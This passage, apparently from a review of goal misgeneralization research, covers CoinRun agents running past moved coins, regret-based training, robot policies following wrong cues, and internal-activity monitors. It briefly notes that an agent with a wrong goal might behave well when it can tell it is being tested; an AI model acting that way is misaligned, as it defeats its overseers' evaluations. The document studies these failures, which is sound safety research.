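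p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

p_agt is the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev is its probability averaged over "devices", policies that pursue nothing in particular. The team calculated −log p for both in a small grid world, so a lower number means a more probable path. A policy that kept going to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it was goal-directed. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it had lost its skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

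*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts an agent as capable if a little further tuning would be enough for it to do well there. The definition covers any kind of training, so it can apply to cloned driving policies, and it doesn't require the network to represent a goal. By this standard, a drone's flight to a decoy chair counts as goal misgeneralization only if the drone could have flown to the real one. If its camera image was too coarse to tell the two chairs apart, the drone lacked the ability to pick out the real one, so the flight doesn't count.

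One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the team flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot past every obstacle and scored worse than if it had done nothing, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving an agent's skills can make such failures worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

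### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few, but getting the coin always coincides with reaching the right-hand end.

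Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They did this much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and even less often when the share was larger.

A success rate alone would have hidden much of the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), which shares the game's name, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that calculation predicts,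 so the coin may have had a little influence on it.

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not aiming for it. The agent might instead have been running to the wall at the end of the level, or simply running right. To test this, the team made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

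The same network also estimated the remaining reward, and this estimate peaked just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. The network's actions and its reward estimate therefore followed different proxies instead of the coin.

### Would a saliency map have predicted the failure?

Before this experiment, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had examined a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They grouped the activity in one of its layers into features, such as "coin" and "buzzsaw", and mapped how each feature raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chance of success. Coins raised the estimate, and in one frame it rose from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

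They also tested their interpretation of the features by editing the network. Blinding it to buzzsaws raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other losses barely changed. When the team instead made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The feature therefore helped the agent avoid buzzsaws, but the agent must also have had other ways of detecting them.

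This is much better support than most saliency maps have, but it still would not have predicted the failure. The coin marked the end of every training level, so seeing it would have predicted success both for an agent pursuing the coin and for one trying to reach the end. The estimate also concerns only whether the agent will succeed, and doesn't choose its moves. When run on levels with a moved coin, the same published network also ignores the coin and heads for the end. Editing the network so that it couldn't detect coins would have been a better test. If it had still finished levels as before, the coin could not have been what guided it.

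Langosco and colleagues drew gradient maps for their agent's estimate, and the maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. This could have warned a developer of a problem, but it would also have led them to suspect that the agent was running to the wall. The test with the permeable wall showed that it was not.

Hilton and colleagues suggest that features become interpretable when training is varied enough. When they trained an agent on only 100 levels, its features were much harder to interpret and often focused on background objects. However, varying the obstacles in CoinRun produced a recognizable coin feature even though the coin was always at the end of the level.

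### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of failure. It compares a true goal with a proxy goal, each defined by its own reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. A standard CoinRun level is non-distinguishing for "get the coin" and "go to the end", while a level with the coin on a side platform is distinguishing.

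The dangerous shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a very small share of the levels in training but a large share of those in use.

If a tester samples n levels at random from the training distribution, the chance of seeing at least one distinguishing level is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. One such level may not reveal the misgeneralization, since an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it. The last column assumes that the agent misses the coin in 41% of distinguishing levels, as in the 2023 experiment.

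| Share of distinguishing levels | Levels needed for a 95% chance of meeting one | Levels needed for a 95% chance of seeing a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 730 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,306 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | about 731,000 |
| 100% (built on purpose) | 1 | 6 |

A tester who looks only at the average score could overlook that an agent ignores the coin. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied failed about 0.5% of levels for ordinary reasons. If 0.1% of levels separate the cue from the cause, ignoring the coin adds only about 0.04 percentage points to that failure rate. Removing the traffic cones and leaving the warning sign, or crossing robot tasks with the wrong camera angles, avoids this problem because every test scene then separates the two.

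Training has the same difficulty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy, which can then lose more than β × C in use. For example, if ε is 0.01 and α is 0.005, training can end with the proxy policy. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, that policy then loses more than 0.72 of a possible 1 in use. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

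### Searching for the revealing levels

The paper's remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels where the policy has high regret, its shortfall from the best possible return:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return under the true goal, π is the policy and θ is the level. A policy that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin has moved, so the adversary keeps picking those levels until the policy changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole level and that the adversary always finds the worst case.

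The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. Ordinary training sampled levels at random, with α set between 0.001% and 10%, or to 0% or 100% for comparison.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
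| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 and 10 | About 10% |

Although 2% helped a lot in CoinRun, that figure is not a general rule. Even in Cheese in the Corner, where the two goals are easy to describe, 1% was too little.

Two adversarial methods did better in most cases. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to those levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels. When a program supplied the exact best return for each level, the editing method was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the team tried.

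Outside simple mazes, researchers usually can't calculate that best return, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely achieved high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimated regret stayed too low and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also could not amplify distinguishing levels if training contained none, unless the edits could create them.

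Both kinds of training need a reward that is correct in the rare levels. A driving policy cloned from recordings has no such reward, so its developers would instead need an expert's actions in the unusual scenes.

### From a cue to a goal

Interventions can reveal that an agent relies on a proxy when it stays competent but follows the wrong cue. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, gave robot policies a familiar scene but named a different object in the instruction. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of them behaved similarly on a physical robot. They usually completed the original task, so they could still handle objects.

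A policy that reaches for the usual object may only be replaying a movement, not pursuing the object. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot policy closed its gripper on empty air where a missing bottle of salad dressing normally stood. A policy that pursued the bottle would have had no reason to do this. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) separates the two explanations by moving objects. When the target moved by 10 centimeters, π0.5 followed it. When the testers swapped the objects and also shifted them, π0.5 followed the object that had taken the original target's place. It did so in all nine tests, even though the instruction named another object. This looks more like a proxy goal than a replayed movement, because the policy adjusted its movements to reach the wrong object.

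Reliance on the wrong cue can also lead to a plain loss of skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy in the form of a readable decision tree, and reports that inspecting the tree exposed the agent's reliance on fixed positions before anyone tested it elsewhere. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, but by the definitions above, an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill. PlanT 2.0's use of its own heading is a different case, because it resembles a mistaken belief that the road is clear more than a goal of driving into traffic.

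The opposite inference, that a policy relying on the right object has the right goal, is even weaker. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. While monsters were around, shields were a causal feature, so a test that removed one would have found a sensible response. Only a scene without monsters could show whether the agent had learned to stay safe or to collect shields. Training on 100-step episodes, which included such scenes, fixed the problem.

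Tests of driving and drone policies can show that a policy depends on an object without showing what goal it pursues. If a car's plan changes when a pedestrian disappears, the plan depends on the pedestrian, but the car could be steering around the person or following them. The drone that followed a moving chair was not flying to a fixed spot on the lawn, but each test rules out only the proxies it was designed to separate from the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity, and shows that if two goals are indistinguishable in training, the agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

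An agent can know the causal structure of its environment and still pursue the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to whatever utility an agent maximizes, so an agent that pursued a proxy almost perfectly under every intervention would have learned that structure too.

An object can also attract an agent without becoming its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a useless key in a maze that a language model had to cross. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key, but it reached the exit in 98.9% of runs. When two equally short paths led to the exit and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A tester who saw only the second maze could easily mistake the key for the model's goal.

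### Measuring preferences

One way to avoid betting on a single proxy is to offer an agent many choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and gave every object a score such that

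P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favored object in 89.73% of the rest. Nothing in training required such consistency, so the agents had acquired something like stable preferences. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked.

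Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color, but Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. After learning to reach a yellow line, their agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so a developer can't safely assume which feature an agent will prefer.

Brown and Young also predicted preferences from an agent's training history, using a model that tracks only ten numbers per agent. After fitting the model to agents trained on one object, they could predict the preferences of agents trained on two. A developer could use such predictions to spot a possible problem before testing an agent in a new environment. So far, the method has been tested on only one network design in simple mazes, with one training run per history. The tester still chooses which features to score, so a preference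 for a place, such as the corner of the maze, would not show up in scores for objects.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Behavior can't always determine an agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks ability, and that one with the wrong goal might behave well during a test because that serves its goal. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite number of behavioral tests may not be enough to identify the goal of an agent that can tell when it is being tested.

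Like saliency maps, readings of a policy's internal activity can mislead us about what drives its behavior. Jiang and colleagues could accurately identify the newly named object from their policies' internal activity even while the robot arms reached for the old one. Changing the activity is a better test of whether it affects behavior. In research listed by MATS, a program for AI safety researchers, a team found eleven channels in a maze-solving network that tracked the goal's location and could partly control the agent by altering them.

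Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, combined both kinds of evidence. They gave the robot policy OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It performed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%), close to its 78% success rate on ordinary instructions, and stalled in the other 25. None of the instructions used to adapt it to these tasks contained a negation, so it may never have learned how to act on "not". Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning would teach the policy to follow prohibitions.

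A simple classifier could identify the task named in the instruction from OpenVLA's internal activity, whether or not the instruction included "not". Adding a fixed pattern to the activity for the instruction words at layer 8 made the robot perform a different task in 12 of 18 runs, so this activity influenced the choice of task. Fixed patterns and one-time edits at layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158 runs, although a classifier could still identify the task there.

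The team then used the classifier as a monitor. In tests where they changed the instruction partway through a run, it gave a disobedient run a higher warning score than an obedient run with the same pair of tasks about 88% of the time. A classifier that saw only the camera image and the instruction reached 87%, so access to the network's internals gave no measurable advantage. For prohibitions, the internal monitor flagged all 95 forbidden actions, but it also flagged all 25 runs in which the robot had stalled and done nothing forbidden, so a program that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done as well.
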